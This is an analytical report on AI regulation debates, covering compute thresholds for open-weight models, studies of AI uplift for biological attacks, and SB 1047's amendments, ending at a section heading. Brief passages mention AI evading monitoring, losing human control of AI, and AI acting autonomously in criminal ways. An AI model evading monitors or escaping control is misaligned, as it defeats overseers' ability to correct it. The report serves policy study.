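In September 2023, The Future Society, a think tank that advises governments, made its proposal for the European Union's AI Act in *Heavy is the Head that Wears the Crown*. The report sorts AI into three tiers and places the most duties on cutting-edge general-purpose models, called Type II. The group wanted to use training compute as a stand-in for how general a model's abilities were until somebody found a better measure.

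1a3orn took the numbers and duties from the full blueprint. Type II began at 10²³ FLOP or 68% on MMLU, and the largest Llama 2 model met both thresholds. The company behind such a model would have to monitor its behaviour continuously and be able to "retract already deployed models". The recall duty alone would have ruled out open release, so The Future Society did not have to propose a ban on it. The group described Meta's release of Llama as a "particularly egregious case of misuse".

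PauseAI, a campaign group, suggested that developers should need approval for training runs above some size, and gave a billion parameters as an example. That threshold would have covered OpenAI's GPT-2, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had been public since 2019 and wrote rambling paragraphs. A small group called StopAI wanted to eliminate all models trained with more than 10²³ FLOP, open or closed. Jeffrey Ladish, who runs Palisade Research, a nonprofit that demonstrates dangerous abilities in AI models, called for urgent government action to prevent the release of Llama 2. He thought the model was more likely to cause over $1 billion in damage than under $1 million.

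The proposals differed a good deal in how they would have treated someone who wanted to publish weights:

| Proposal | Trigger | Main duty | Could an open release comply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAIS, 2023 | 10²³ FLOP, 80 billion parameters or 70% on MMLU | Licence, probably with security and gradual deployment | Not if the regulator enforced those conditions strictly |
| CAIP, August 2023 | 70% on MMLU or a trillion tokens, among other tests | Licence | Only with the agency's consent; CAIP later exempted existing models |
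| CAIP, by January 2024 | 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP or 85% on MMLU | No open release | No |
| The Future Society, 2023 | 10²³ FLOP or 68% on MMLU | Recall and continuous monitoring | No |
| PauseAI | A billion parameters, as an example | Approval before training | Only if the government approved the training |
| StopAI | 10²³ FLOP | No such models at all | No |

PauseAI and StopAI proposed caps on computing. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had also called in *Time* magazine in March 2023 for a worldwide ceiling on training compute that would fall over the years. The Future of Life Institute's pause letter, published the same month, amounted to a six-month cap at the level of GPT-4.

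People who want caps on computing usually fear losing control of AI more than they fear its misuse. MIRI (2024) told the NTIA that its answers about open weights would mainly concern powerful autonomous systems and the risk of losing human control over them. On this view, a company could cause a disaster with a model it never publishes, so the time to stop it is before training. Keeping the weights closed would reduce the danger but not remove it. A cap would therefore restrict OpenAI as much as Meta, so the accusation of protecting closed companies fits people like Yudkowsky poorly.

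### What governments adopted

Governments chose higher thresholds and lighter duties. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, or 10²³ for those trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Developers of these models had to tell the government about their training plans, how they protected the weights, and the results of safety tests. According to RAND's *General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) Models and GPAI Models with Systemic Risk*, the legal basis for this reporting was the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct industry for national security. A company that sent in its reports could still publish its weights. When the Commerce Department drafted detailed rules, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) complained that quarterly reports were too frequent and asked for annual ones. President Trump revoked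 the order in January 2025.

The order also led the NTIA, the agency to which CAIS had sent its 10²³ threshold, to study open weights. The NTIA recommended that the government require audits of some closed models where it had the authority, because the best closed models show what open ones will be able to do later.

In the European Union, the dispute was over exemptions from the AI Act. During the final negotiations, the Future of Life Institute (2023) warned against loopholes for providers of general-purpose models and wanted a new AI Office to hold talks with them about planned releases. Hugging Face, GitHub and other open-source organisations lobbied for clearer exemptions, and France and Germany resisted strict rules for such models. 1a3orn suspected The Future Society of trying to get a ban into the Act, but admitted to guessing. The deal of December 2023 exempts developers who publish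 a model under a free licence from some paperwork, but they must still have a copyright policy and summarise the training data. The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Their makers must notify the Commission, assess and reduce risks, and report incidents, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. Open developers can do all of this, although reducing risks is harder when they cannot change the copies other people hold. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the EU covers more models and a wider set of harms than any American state law, but the Act does not ban open release.

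### Which open models crossed the lines

The rule of thumb from earlier, six operations per parameter per token, gives about 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP for the largest Llama 2. It works the same way for two later open models. An institute in Abu Dhabi released Falcon 180B in September 2023, after training it on 3.5 trillion tokens:

6 × (1.8 × 10¹¹) × (3.5 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, after training it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

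6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

| Model | Training compute | 10²³ (CAIS, The Future Society, StopAI) | 3 × 10²⁴ (CAIP, by January 2024) | 10²⁵ (EU) | 10²⁶ (US order) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 8.4 × 10²³ | Over | Under | Under | Under |
| Falcon 180B | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | Over | Over | Under | Under |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Over | Over | Over | Under |

So 1a3orn was right that several groups had chosen compute thresholds that existing open models exceeded. Llama 2 came out in July 2023, a few weeks after CAIS's comment, but the first LLaMA was already circulating, and training its largest version had also taken more than 10²³ FLOP.

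Falcon exceeded CAIP's threshold by only a quarter. Its developers could have stayed below it by stopping training at 2.7 trillion tokens, which would have made the model only slightly worse. 1a3orn also noted that a group in the United Arab Emirates might have ignored an American law. Once the group had posted the weights, Americans could download them as easily as anyone else.

The safety groups repeatedly said that their rules would affect very few developers, and by their own count they were right. The Future Society listed about 10 providers of Type II models and 14 of the less capable Type I. Six companies were on both lists, for a total of 18, compared with more than 400 companies building generative AI systems on top of such models. But nearly everyone in open source belongs to that larger group and depends on models that others publish. A rule that binds only Meta and a few others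 can still deprive thousands of people of the next Llama, even if it places no obligations on them.

### How fair was the slogan?

By this point many developers were describing the whole dispute as an attack on open source. In *It's Time to Fight for Open Source Again*, Jeffries pointed out that open-source code underlies 90% of the world's software and that Linux runs the major cloud services. This was mostly irrelevant, because the proposals concerned the weights of large models and none would have affected Linux. But the programmers who made the comparison had spent their careers watching openness make software safer, and they expected the same of AI.

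Scott Alexander, a writer sympathetic to AI safety, gives nearly the opposite account in *Open Questions On Open Weights*, published on Astral Codex Ten. In his view, most safety organisations have quietly stayed neutral, while a few have proposed policies that are incompatible with open weights but regard this as an unfortunate side effect. He says he knows of none that has made the issue a central part of its activism.

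Alexander is probably right about most groups, and 1a3orn also conceded that plenty of people worried about AI were not trying to ban anything. "Collateral damage" describes The Future Society's recall duty reasonably well. It does not describe what Larsen and Ladish wanted, because their purpose was to prevent releases. Larsen set his threshold by looking up the score of the best open model and wanted to keep later open models from beating it. Ladish wanted the government to stop a particular release.

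1a3orn also accused safety groups of sending their plans to officials and legislative staff without being forthcoming to the public. The accusation does not fit CAIP well, since it announced its plan on public forums and Larsen answered critics there in detail. It applies better to CAIS. In its newsletter, CAIS told a general audience about licences for a few frontier systems and reassured open-source developers, while its comment to the NTIA contained the number that would have worried them.

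Some critics proposed writing laws that would cover only the deployment of models. *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024), published by Answer.AI, a laboratory that Howard co-founded, distinguishes releasing a model, which means publishing the weights, from deploying it in a product or service. Laws limited to deployment would leave open source alone but still cover OpenAI and Google, which mainly deploy. This would satisfy people concerned about what large companies do with their own models, but not Larsen, who worried about what strangers would do with the weights. The strangers he had in mind would not obey a rule about deployment.

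### The case for counting FLOP

A FLOP total is known before training starts, and an inspector could check it because a company needs thousands of chips to train a frontier model. Algorithms and data are much easier to copy than chips, and in an October 2023 comment the Center for AI Policy called computing power the "difficult-to-obtain ingredient" of modern AI.

The amount of computing used to train a model also gave some indication of its ability. In its 2023 *Response to the OSTP Request for Information National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence*, GovAI, a British research centre on AI governance, told the White House science office that more compute, larger datasets and more parameters "predictably lead to more capable models". A sufficiently high compute threshold exempts almost every university and start-up. It also has an advantage over a test like MMLU, whose result depends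 on how the examiner words the questions, and which a developer could deliberately fail.

Sara Hooker, who then led the research arm of the AI company Cohere, published the fullest case against thresholds in July 2024, in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. Her central objection is that the relation between compute and ability keeps changing. For example, Meta's Llama 3 8B outperformed Falcon 180B, though by the same rule of thumb Llama took only about 7 × 10²³ FLOP to train, a fifth of Falcon's total. CAIP's threshold would therefore have banned the release of Falcon but not of the stronger Llama.

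Hooker also argued that much of the improvement in AI comes after the main training run, when engineers fine-tune a model, connect it to tools or let it work longer on each answer. Little of this adds to the total training compute. Researchers can predict how much better a larger model will get at guessing the next word, but they cannot reliably predict which abilities it will gain, let alone which dangerous ones. Nobody had shown that a model's abilities change in any particular way at 10²⁶ FLOP. Developers can also train a small model on the output of a large one, and it is unclear whether the large model's compute should count toward the small model's total.

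She suggested keeping thresholds but adjusting them as the field advanced, for instance by covering the top few per cent of each year's models. She also suggested that regulators combine compute with other signs of risk. The year before, a commenter on CAIP's launch had similarly suggested that an agency set the threshold each year as a percentage of the state of the art.

One reply to Hooker is that a threshold only has to determine whom the government looks at. Larsen had defended his definition on the grounds that it described the models over which the agency would have authority, and that the agency would then let the harmless ones through. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, likewise called the EU's 10²⁵ line imperfect but the best method available. This reply is good if developers who cross the line only have to file a report, but poor if they are barred from publishing,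 because a crude measure then determines what can be published.

Everyone agrees that thresholds have to change, but they disagree about whether to raise or lower them. A threshold tied to each year's best models will rise as companies spend more. That spares small developers, but it also ends supervision of last year's frontier models, even if they are no safer. If a threshold is instead tied to a fixed level of danger, it has to fall as algorithms improve. CAIS wanted its figure updated to account for algorithmic improvements, and 1a3orn correctly took this to mean lowering it.

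How far the threshold would fall depends on the pace of those improvements. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, puts it at about sixfold a year. If CAIS's proposed agency had lowered the threshold at that rate from 10²³ FLOP in 2023, it would have reached about 2.8 × 10²¹ FLOP two years later. A single server with eight A100 chips, running at 40% of its peak speed, can do that much computation in about a month. Many university departments own such a server. The rule would then no longer apply only to frontier companies, and enforcing it would require the kind of monitoring that Howard, Kapoor and Narayanan had predicted.

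One of CAIP's commenters argued that if a regulation is going to matter when AI becomes dangerous, it will have to affect a great many developers by then, and its supporters should say so from the start. That seems right, and it would have been more honest than promising that hardly anyone would notice.

### What Anthropic disclosed in 2026

Legal scholars had begun to doubt the thresholds by early 2025. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, observed that governments were writing laws on the assumption that bigger training runs produce better models, just as the leading companies were turning to "reasoning", in which a model does more computing while it answers. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, proposed regulating large AI developers as companies, instead of regulating particular models or their uses. Such a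 law would apply to Meta but not to a student who fine-tunes a model, whatever the model's FLOP total.

The strongest evidence came from Anthropic, which had supported thresholds. On 4 December 2026 its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), published figures on how the company's models had improved in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, so Biden's order would have missed them. That figure includes the later stages of training, according to a discussion begun by backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, though one participant pointed out that the very largest Claude models may have used more, since the claim covers only "most" models.

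Llama 3.1 405B, an open model released in 2024, took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. That may well have been more computing than went into some of the Claude models that were far ahead of it two years later. Hooker's main criticism of the 10²⁶ line has held up very well.

Kaplan was replying to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had suggested that companies pace themselves by pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. But Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index, because later training had improved them. A limit on loss alone might push companies to do more later training, which can also cause safety problems. Anthropic prefers to combine tests of what the finished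 model can do, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and estimates of how much AI contributes to building the next system.

Anthropic still supports compute thresholds. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that the company saw 10²⁶ FLOPs as a starting point when it supported California's SB 53, and that it had recommended 10²⁵ since June 2026, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He expected the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently. Anthropic wants the threshold to apply only to large developers, so it would not be aimed at a volunteer project, even one that passed 10²⁵.

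A treaty that caps training runs depends on inspectors finding every cluster of chips big enough to matter, but backslashN feared that clusters too small to monitor might already be enough, or soon would be. Another participant added that a secret project would be easier to run than one such plan assumed, so a pause could not last as long.

Larsen has also moved on from counting the FLOP in each model. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that AI companies log everything they run on their chips and limit the share of their computing used to make models more capable. In their example, that share falls from 66% to 20%, with 51% going to serving customers.

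## How strong was the evidence that open models were dangerous?

Most of the 2023 proposals relied on a forecast that someone would eventually use a capable open model to do enormous harm. Critics called the forecast unscientific, and they were largely right about the studies that safety groups cited. But part of the case for restriction needed no studies, because it followed from what publishing a model involves.

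A company cannot recall a model's weights after publishing them, and people who have the weights can remove the safeguards. The company therefore has to assess the model correctly before release, including what it might do after other people modify it.

In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) agreed that open source had so far done far more good than harm. Publishing the code of ordinary software helps defenders more than attackers, but they expected the balance to shift as AI models became more capable. Flaws in a neural network take a long time to study and often have no simple fix. Even if the developer finds one, nobody has to install it, and criminals have good reason not to. Publishing one model can also endanger others, since researchers had used open models to find attacks that worked on GPT-4 and Claude.

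The paper's recommendations were milder than its reputation. Seger and colleagues wanted developers to assess the risks before releasing a highly capable model, and to consider alternatives such as a gradual release or special access for researchers and auditors. They wanted governments to enforce safety measures when the stakes were high enough, with licensing as one of several options. In a footnote, they wrote that they did not consider existing models too risky and were making no prediction about the next generation. Elsewhere, however, they called it "prudent to assume" that the next generation could be capable enough to pose extreme risks.

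### Mozilla's statement and the idea of marginal risk

At the end of October 2023, Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, published the best-known reply, the *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*. It conceded that people could abuse open models, but said the same was true of proprietary technology, and that public access and scrutiny made technology safer. It warned that hasty regulation could concentrate power, and called openness "an antidote, not a poison". The 1,821 signatories included LeCun, Ng and Narayanan, as well as staff of Meta, Hugging Face and the French company Mistral, which all released open models. The Nobel laureate Maria Ressa and the security expert Bruce Schneier also signed, as did Joy Buolamwini and Deborah Raji, known for exposing bias in commercial AI.

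The statement contained no data. It also argued against the idea that tight proprietary control was "the only path" to safety, a stronger claim than Seger and colleagues had made. The signatories said they disagreed among themselves about how to manage and release open models, so a person could have signed and still wanted a few future models withheld.

A more careful argument came four months later. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, asked what open models add to dangers that already exist. They called this addition the marginal risk. Several of the 25 authors had signed Mozilla's statement, but another was Dawn Song, who had signed the CAIS statement on extinction. They proposed that anyone who claims that open models make some kind of misuse worse should take six steps:

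1. Identify the threat: who would carry out the attack, how, and with what resources.
2. Establish how large the risk is without open models.
3. Describe the defences that society already has.
4. Show what open models add, given that risk and those defences.
5. Consider how easily defenders could respond to the addition, perhaps by using AI themselves.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

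A model can write fraudulent emails, for example, but so can a person, and spam filters are meant to catch both. A study that shows only that a model can write convincing fraudulent emails is therefore just a first step toward showing that the model increases the risk of fraud.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to seven studies of misuse, on subjects from voice-cloning scams to biological weapons, and judged six of them incomplete. The biological study lacked four steps entirely, including any evidence of marginal risk. The researchers added that an incomplete study may still be correct. But it cannot show on its own that open models have made the world more dangerous.

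"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" assessed two cases. It judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for software that automatically finds security flaws, since attackers already had such tools and defenders could use the new ones too. It judged the marginal risk to be considerable for fake sexual images of real people. Users had fine-tuned open image models to depict particular women, the results had already hurt people, and many of the models ran on an ordinary laptop. The best evidence of harm from open models in early 2024 therefore concerned fake sexual images, which hardly came up in the argument about licences and catastrophe.

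The framework has limits, some of which the paper listed. The framework does not weigh risks against benefits, and it cannot account for dangers nobody has thought of. In a footnote, the paper also excluded the possibility of AI taking over, the main worry of groups such as MIRI.

The result also depends on the baseline. Suppose each new open model makes some attack 10% more likely to succeed than the model before it did. Someone who compares each release only with the last will find a small marginal risk every time, but after ten releases the chance of success will have grown by a factor of about 2.6 (1.1¹⁰). The second step avoids this problem if analysts follow it literally and compare each release with a world without any open models, but a developer who wants to publish has an incentive to use the previous release instead.

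### The dispute over bioterrorism

Supporters of restriction cited biological weapons more than any other danger. In November 2023, 1a3orn, who later compiled the list of proposed bans, looked up every citation on the subject in Seger and colleagues' paper and reported the results in *Propaganda or Science*. The essay proposed two tests. The first was whether there is evidence that a model provides information people cannot easily get elsewhere, such as from a search engine or a textbook. The second was whether there is evidence that lack of information is what stops people from making biological weapons. Other obstacles may remain even when people have the information. Most people who understand how an atomic bomb works, for example, cannot build one because they cannot get the uranium.

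Some of the citations led to Anthropic, which had spent more than 150 hours with biosecurity experts testing its models. It concluded that a model without safeguards could help a bad actor more than the internet alone. It thought the effect was probably small in 2023 but might become serious in two to three years. Anthropic did not publish the data. 1a3orn considered this some evidence, but not a sound basis for policy.

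Many of the other citations led back to a single classroom exercise by Soice and colleagues, in which students without scientific training asked several chatbots how someone might cause a pandemic. The chatbots named four candidate pathogens and gave general advice about obtaining one. No group of students tried to find the same information with a search engine, and the paper did not discuss whether they could have. 1a3orn ran a few searches and thought most of the information was easy to find.

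A second study from largely the same team, by Gopal and colleagues, appeared while 1a3orn was writing. Participants with some training in biology questioned two versions of Llama 2 about the 1918 influenza virus, one of them altered not to refuse. The participants found several of the key steps to obtaining the virus, but not all. Again, no comparison group used only the internet, and the researchers had already found every step in public sources. They argued that this did not matter, because models make even public information easier to find and understand. 1a3orn answered that one could have said the same about Google.

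This criticism was correct and damaging. Without a comparison group, the two experiments could not have shown that a model makes no difference, so they could only have produced alarming results or none. 1a3orn also pointed out that Open Philanthropy had funded much of the chain, including the laboratory behind the two experiments and the institute that published Seger and colleagues' paper. 1a3orn suggested that the funder may have wanted papers to cite in support of a policy it had already chosen.

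The evidence for that suggestion is weak. In the replies to *Propaganda or Science*, one reader noted that Open Philanthropy had also funded the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, where a researcher had written a paper that 1a3orn cited for the opposite view. An employee of another funded group could recall only one project that the funder had suggested. Gopal and colleagues wanted developers who release weights to be liable for catastrophes and to carry insurance. They did not propose a ban, though 1a3orn thought these requirements would have much the same effect.

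1a3orn's opponents conceded much of the scientific argument. A co-author of Seger and colleagues' paper said the criticism of the cited literature was valid. A co-author of the second experiment agreed that a search-only group would have made it more rigorous, and that it did not show that existing open models significantly helped non-experts.

But several readers objected that 1a3orn had answered the wrong claim. They worried about later models, which would be more capable and just as impossible to recall, and had never thought that Llama 2 could help a terrorist much. One self-described pro-open-source reader warned that "AI isn't useful for making bioweapons" was ultimately a losing argument, because AI was getting better at almost everything.

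1a3orn admitted that the distinction between current and future models had deserved more attention, but replied that the paper talked about future models when it described dangers and about present ones when it recommended policies. This is a little harsh, since it is too late for a government to act once a dangerous model is public. But 1a3orn was right that if the danger lay in the future, experiments on Llama 2 could not establish it, and the paper needed an argument about where the technology was going.

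Some biosecurity researchers said they could not publish their best evidence because it might help someone carry out an attack. That fear is reasonable, but it means outsiders have to trust the researchers a great deal. 1a3orn suggested that an organisation in this position should invite critics to work with it on the secret material and pay them for their time.

### What the controlled studies found

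Two studies published in January 2024 had the comparison group that the earlier ones lacked. The first, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), had 12 teams of three researchers at RAND play terrorists. Each team got one of four scenarios, such as a doomsday cult that wanted a global catastrophe, and had seven weeks to write an attack plan. Four teams had only the internet, and the other eight also had one of two language models from the summer of 2023. Eight experts in biology and security scored the plans from 1 to 9, where 7 or more meant satisfactory.

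Plans written without a model scored 3.52 on average, and plans written with one scored 3.30. With so few teams, the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.64). No plan was satisfactory.

This was good evidence that the models of 2023 did not turn amateurs into competent attackers, but weaker evidence that they did not help at all. The published statistics imply a margin of error of about one point either way, so a real improvement of half a point could have gone unnoticed. One of the models also refused so many questions that its users went back to Google, whereas someone with an open model could have removed the refusals. However, the best plan came from an extra team experienced in getting around refusals, and Mouton and colleagues attributed its biology score to careful reading of published papers, not to the model.

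The second study, OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), tested 50 biologists who had doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 people who had taken at least one university course in biology. Half of each group used only the internet, and the other half also used GPT-4. To avoid refusals, OpenAI gave the experts who used GPT-4 a version that answered dangerous questions. Everyone worked alone on five tasks, one for each stage of making a biological threat.

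| Group | Gain in accuracy with GPT-4 | Gain in completeness with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.88 points out of 10 | 0.82 |
| Students | 0.25 | 0.41 |

None of the gains in OpenAI's trial was statistically significant, though OpenAI warned that a trial of this size could detect only very large effects. OpenAI interpreted the results as a sign that GPT-4 might help experts find information. Walsh (2024) reported in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that critics objected to a statistical correction that changed which results counted as significant. He added that the trial measured whether people could find information, and that making a weapon takes much more.

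Critics could point to the lack of a clear effect in the first proper experiments, and safety advocates could point to the rise in the experts' scores. The experiments supported Seger and colleagues' statement that existing models were probably not dangerous enough, but did not settle whether later ones would be.

### The government's answer in 2024

In March 2024, Mozilla (2024) and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, urged the White House and Congress to "exercise great caution" before regulating the publication of open models. The NTIA was then preparing the study of open weights that Biden's order required.

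The NTIA largely agreed in its July report. It judged open models by their marginal risk and found too little evidence either to justify restricting them or to conclude that restrictions would never be justified. It therefore recommended that the government collect evidence of the risks, evaluate it against agreed warning signs, and be ready to act, possibly by restricting access to some weights.

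Open-source developers had won on policy, since nothing would stop them from publishing their models. But the NTIA had not settled whether open models were dangerous, and its plan would work only if someone kept monitoring them. The government would have only as much warning as the time open models took to catch up with the best closed ones.

### Where the evidence stands in 2026

Models now help people with biology far more than they did in 2023. The International AI Safety Report 2026, a scientific review that Bengio chaired, noted that several developers had added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. In a trial that Anthropic published in 2026 with its assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 out of 1 on a planning task with AI models and 0.37 with only the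 internet, and this time the difference was statistically significant. Even the best plans contained mistakes that would have made them fail.

So 1a3orn's first test now has a different result, because a search engine is no longer a substitute for a model when the user is an expert. The second test, about what really stops people, still favours the critics, because carrying out a procedure is evidently much harder than reading about it. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) had 153 novices do real laboratory work. Those with models did about 1.4 times as well on a typical task as those without, but the plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models may not have helped at all.

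AI agents may remove that barrier too. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* reports that Richard Moulange, one of Seger's co-authors, expects people to give their biological questions to agents that run specialised design software for them. Most of that software is open source and has no safeguards.

These trials mostly used closed models, so their relevance to open models depends on how quickly they catch up. The lag in general ability is short, averaging four months in the first part of 2026 according to Epoch AI, a research group. According to Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, the Chinese model Kimi K3 brought open models closer to the frontier than at any time since DeepSeek R1, an earlier Chinese release.

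Open-weight models lag further behind the frontier in cybersecurity. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap at six to seven months.

If biology follows a similar pattern, open models would reach the level of Anthropic's trial around the end of 2026, without Anthropic's safeguards. The nonprofit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2, a leading Chinese open model that was only a few months behind closed ones on cyber and biology tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the risky tasks it was given, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

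Anthropic takes the danger seriously enough to offer its strongest model in two forms. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, while organisations must apply for Mythos. These limits last half a year, which is enough time to repair a lot of software, provided that defenders get the closed model first and use it. Uren (2026) therefore went too far in arguing, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, that open models had made such limits pointless. But the limits only give defenders time to prepare for the danger, and cannot prevent it.

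*When is it important that open-weight models aren't released*, a forum post, contains one of the few estimates of how many people open models might kill. It estimates that open models able to significantly help amateurs make bioweapons would cause around 100,000 deaths a year on average, mostly by slightly raising the chance of a pandemic like COVID-19. The post puts COVID's death toll at 30 million and the added chance at "somewhat more than 0.1%" a year. An added chance of exactly 0.1% would give 30,000 deaths a year, and reaching 100,000 would take about 0.33%. The post calls the estimate quite uncertain because it depends heavily on how many moderately competent bioterrorists there are.

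### Predictions that aged badly

Of the safety advocates' predictions, Ladish's forecast about Llama 2 looks worst, since nobody has shown that the model caused anything like a billion dollars of damage. Seger and colleagues' advice to treat the next generation of models as potentially dangerous came about a generation too early. Anthropic's 2023 warning was more accurate. Two years later, the company could no longer rule out that its models would help novices, and it tightened its safeguards. But its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also told Congress of a substantial risk that models would fill in "all the missing pieces" within two to three years. The plans that failed and the novices who struggled in 2026 suggest that models still don't fill in all of them.

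The critics made worse mistakes about the pace of progress. 1a3orn doubted that AI agents equipped with scientific tools would be "actually useful at all", but agents now finish software projects that would take a skilled person a day or more. A reader of the same essay thought it quite possible that within two years the government would ban open models better than GPT-4, but it did not, and developers have released many such models.

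Kapoor and colleagues' low risk rating for automated flaw-finding is also out of date, though they had stated that it assumed defenders would keep the better tools and the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the open model GLM 5.3 had turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks for about $1,000 each, after the fixes became public but before users received the update. Firefox's maker, Mozilla, had organised the statement that public scrutiny makes technology safer. That may still be true over the long run, since scrutiny also exposes the flaws that need fixing, but it now requires defenders to deliver fixes to users before attackers can use a model to turn those fixes into attacks.

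## What would SB 1047 have required of people who release or modify open models?

Under SB 1047, a developer would have tested its own model and decided whether to release it, and California's attorney general could have sued a developer that broke the rules. The bill did not require a licence, and no version of it banned open models by name. People who only studied or modified somebody else's model would almost never have had any obligations. It is less clear whether the few companies able to train the largest models could still have published the weights.

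SB 1047's requirements for open models changed during 2024. The legislature amended the bill ten times between March and August, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024), so critics and supporters were often arguing about different versions.

### Six months of amendments

Wiener introduced SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act*, in the California Legislature on 7 February 2024. It applied to "covered models", which then meant any model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP in 2024, and any other model likely to perform about as well on standard tests.

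Before training such a model, a developer would have had to decide whether it could make a "positive safety determination". This meant reasonably excluding the possibility that the model had, or might come close to having, a hazardous capability, even after other people modified it. A capability was hazardous if it made certain disasters significantly easier to cause. These were mainly mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and equally large damage from an AI that acted on its own in ways that would be criminal for a human. The developer would have had to certify its reasons under penalty of perjury.

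Under the February bill, a developer that could not rule out a hazardous capability in a covered model could still have trained it if the remaining risk was not unreasonable. But the developer would have had to secure the weights, be able to shut the model down, and follow all relevant official guidance and industry best practice. Before release, it would also have needed reasonable safeguards to prevent people from causing a disaster with the model or a modified copy. A company that sold access through its own servers might have met this last requirement, but publishing the weights would have made it impossible to meet, because anyone could then fine-tune the safeguards away. The bill would in effect have banned publishing the weights of any covered model whose developer was unsure how dangerous it was.

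In April the California Legislature renamed the determination a "limited duty exemption", but the test stayed much the same. The big changes for open developers came on 5 June, when a new text dropped the comparison with other models' performance and covered only models whose training took more than 10²⁶ FLOP and cost more than $100 million. Developers now had to give "reasonable assurance" that a model was not hazardous, which did not mean full or practical certainty. A model fine-tuned with more than 25% of the computing used to train the original would count as a new model, and the original developer would no longer be responsible for it.

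Later that month, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) described further amendments. The amendments removed the exemption, so every developer of a covered model would have the same duties, and replaced the 25% rule with a fixed cutoff of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The two rules give nearly the same cutoff for a model at the 10²⁶ threshold, but the fixed cutoff does not rise for bigger models. In July the bill still set no minimum cost for fine-tuning, as the law firm Orrick (2024) noted, so falling prices could have brought smaller developers under it.

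Wiener announced the last major changes on 15 August. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the CAIS Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill, listed them in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. The amended bill required developers to take "reasonable care", the usual negligence standard, meaning the care a reasonable person would take in the same situation. Fine-tuning counted only if it also cost more than $10 million. The amendments removed the planned new regulator, the Frontier Model Division.

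| | February | June and July | Final text, August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered model | Over 10²⁶ FLOP, or similar performance | Over 10²⁶ FLOP and $100 million | Same as in June |
| Fine-tuning that creates a new covered model | None | 25% of the original computing, then 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and over $10 million |
| Safety standard | Reasonably exclude hazardous capabilities | Reasonable assurance | Reasonable care |
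| Shutdown | All copies in "a person's" possession | Copies the developer controls | Copies the developer controls |
| Outside audits | "As appropriate" | From 2028 | Every year from 2026 |
| Maximum fine | 10% of development cost, then 30% | Same as in February | 10% of computing cost, then 30%, only after harm or imminent risk |
| Oversight | Frontier Model Division | The division, under a board of five | A board of nine, with an existing agency |
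| CalCompute, a public computing cluster | Department of Technology has it built | Same as in February | Plan for a cluster, preferably at the University of California |

Some amendments made the bill stricter. Foley's *California Dreamin'* (2024) observed that the July text restricted commercial and public use of a dangerous model but didn't mention private use, so a company might have kept using one in-house. The final text covered any use except training and testing the model or complying with the law. It also brought audits forward by two years. From 2027, the state's Government Operations Agency would have updated the FLOP figures every year, but it could have adjusted the dollar amounts only for inflation.

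### Four cases under the final text

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) put nearly all its duties on the "developer", meaning anyone who trained a covered model or fine-tuned one past the bill's thresholds for both compute and cost.

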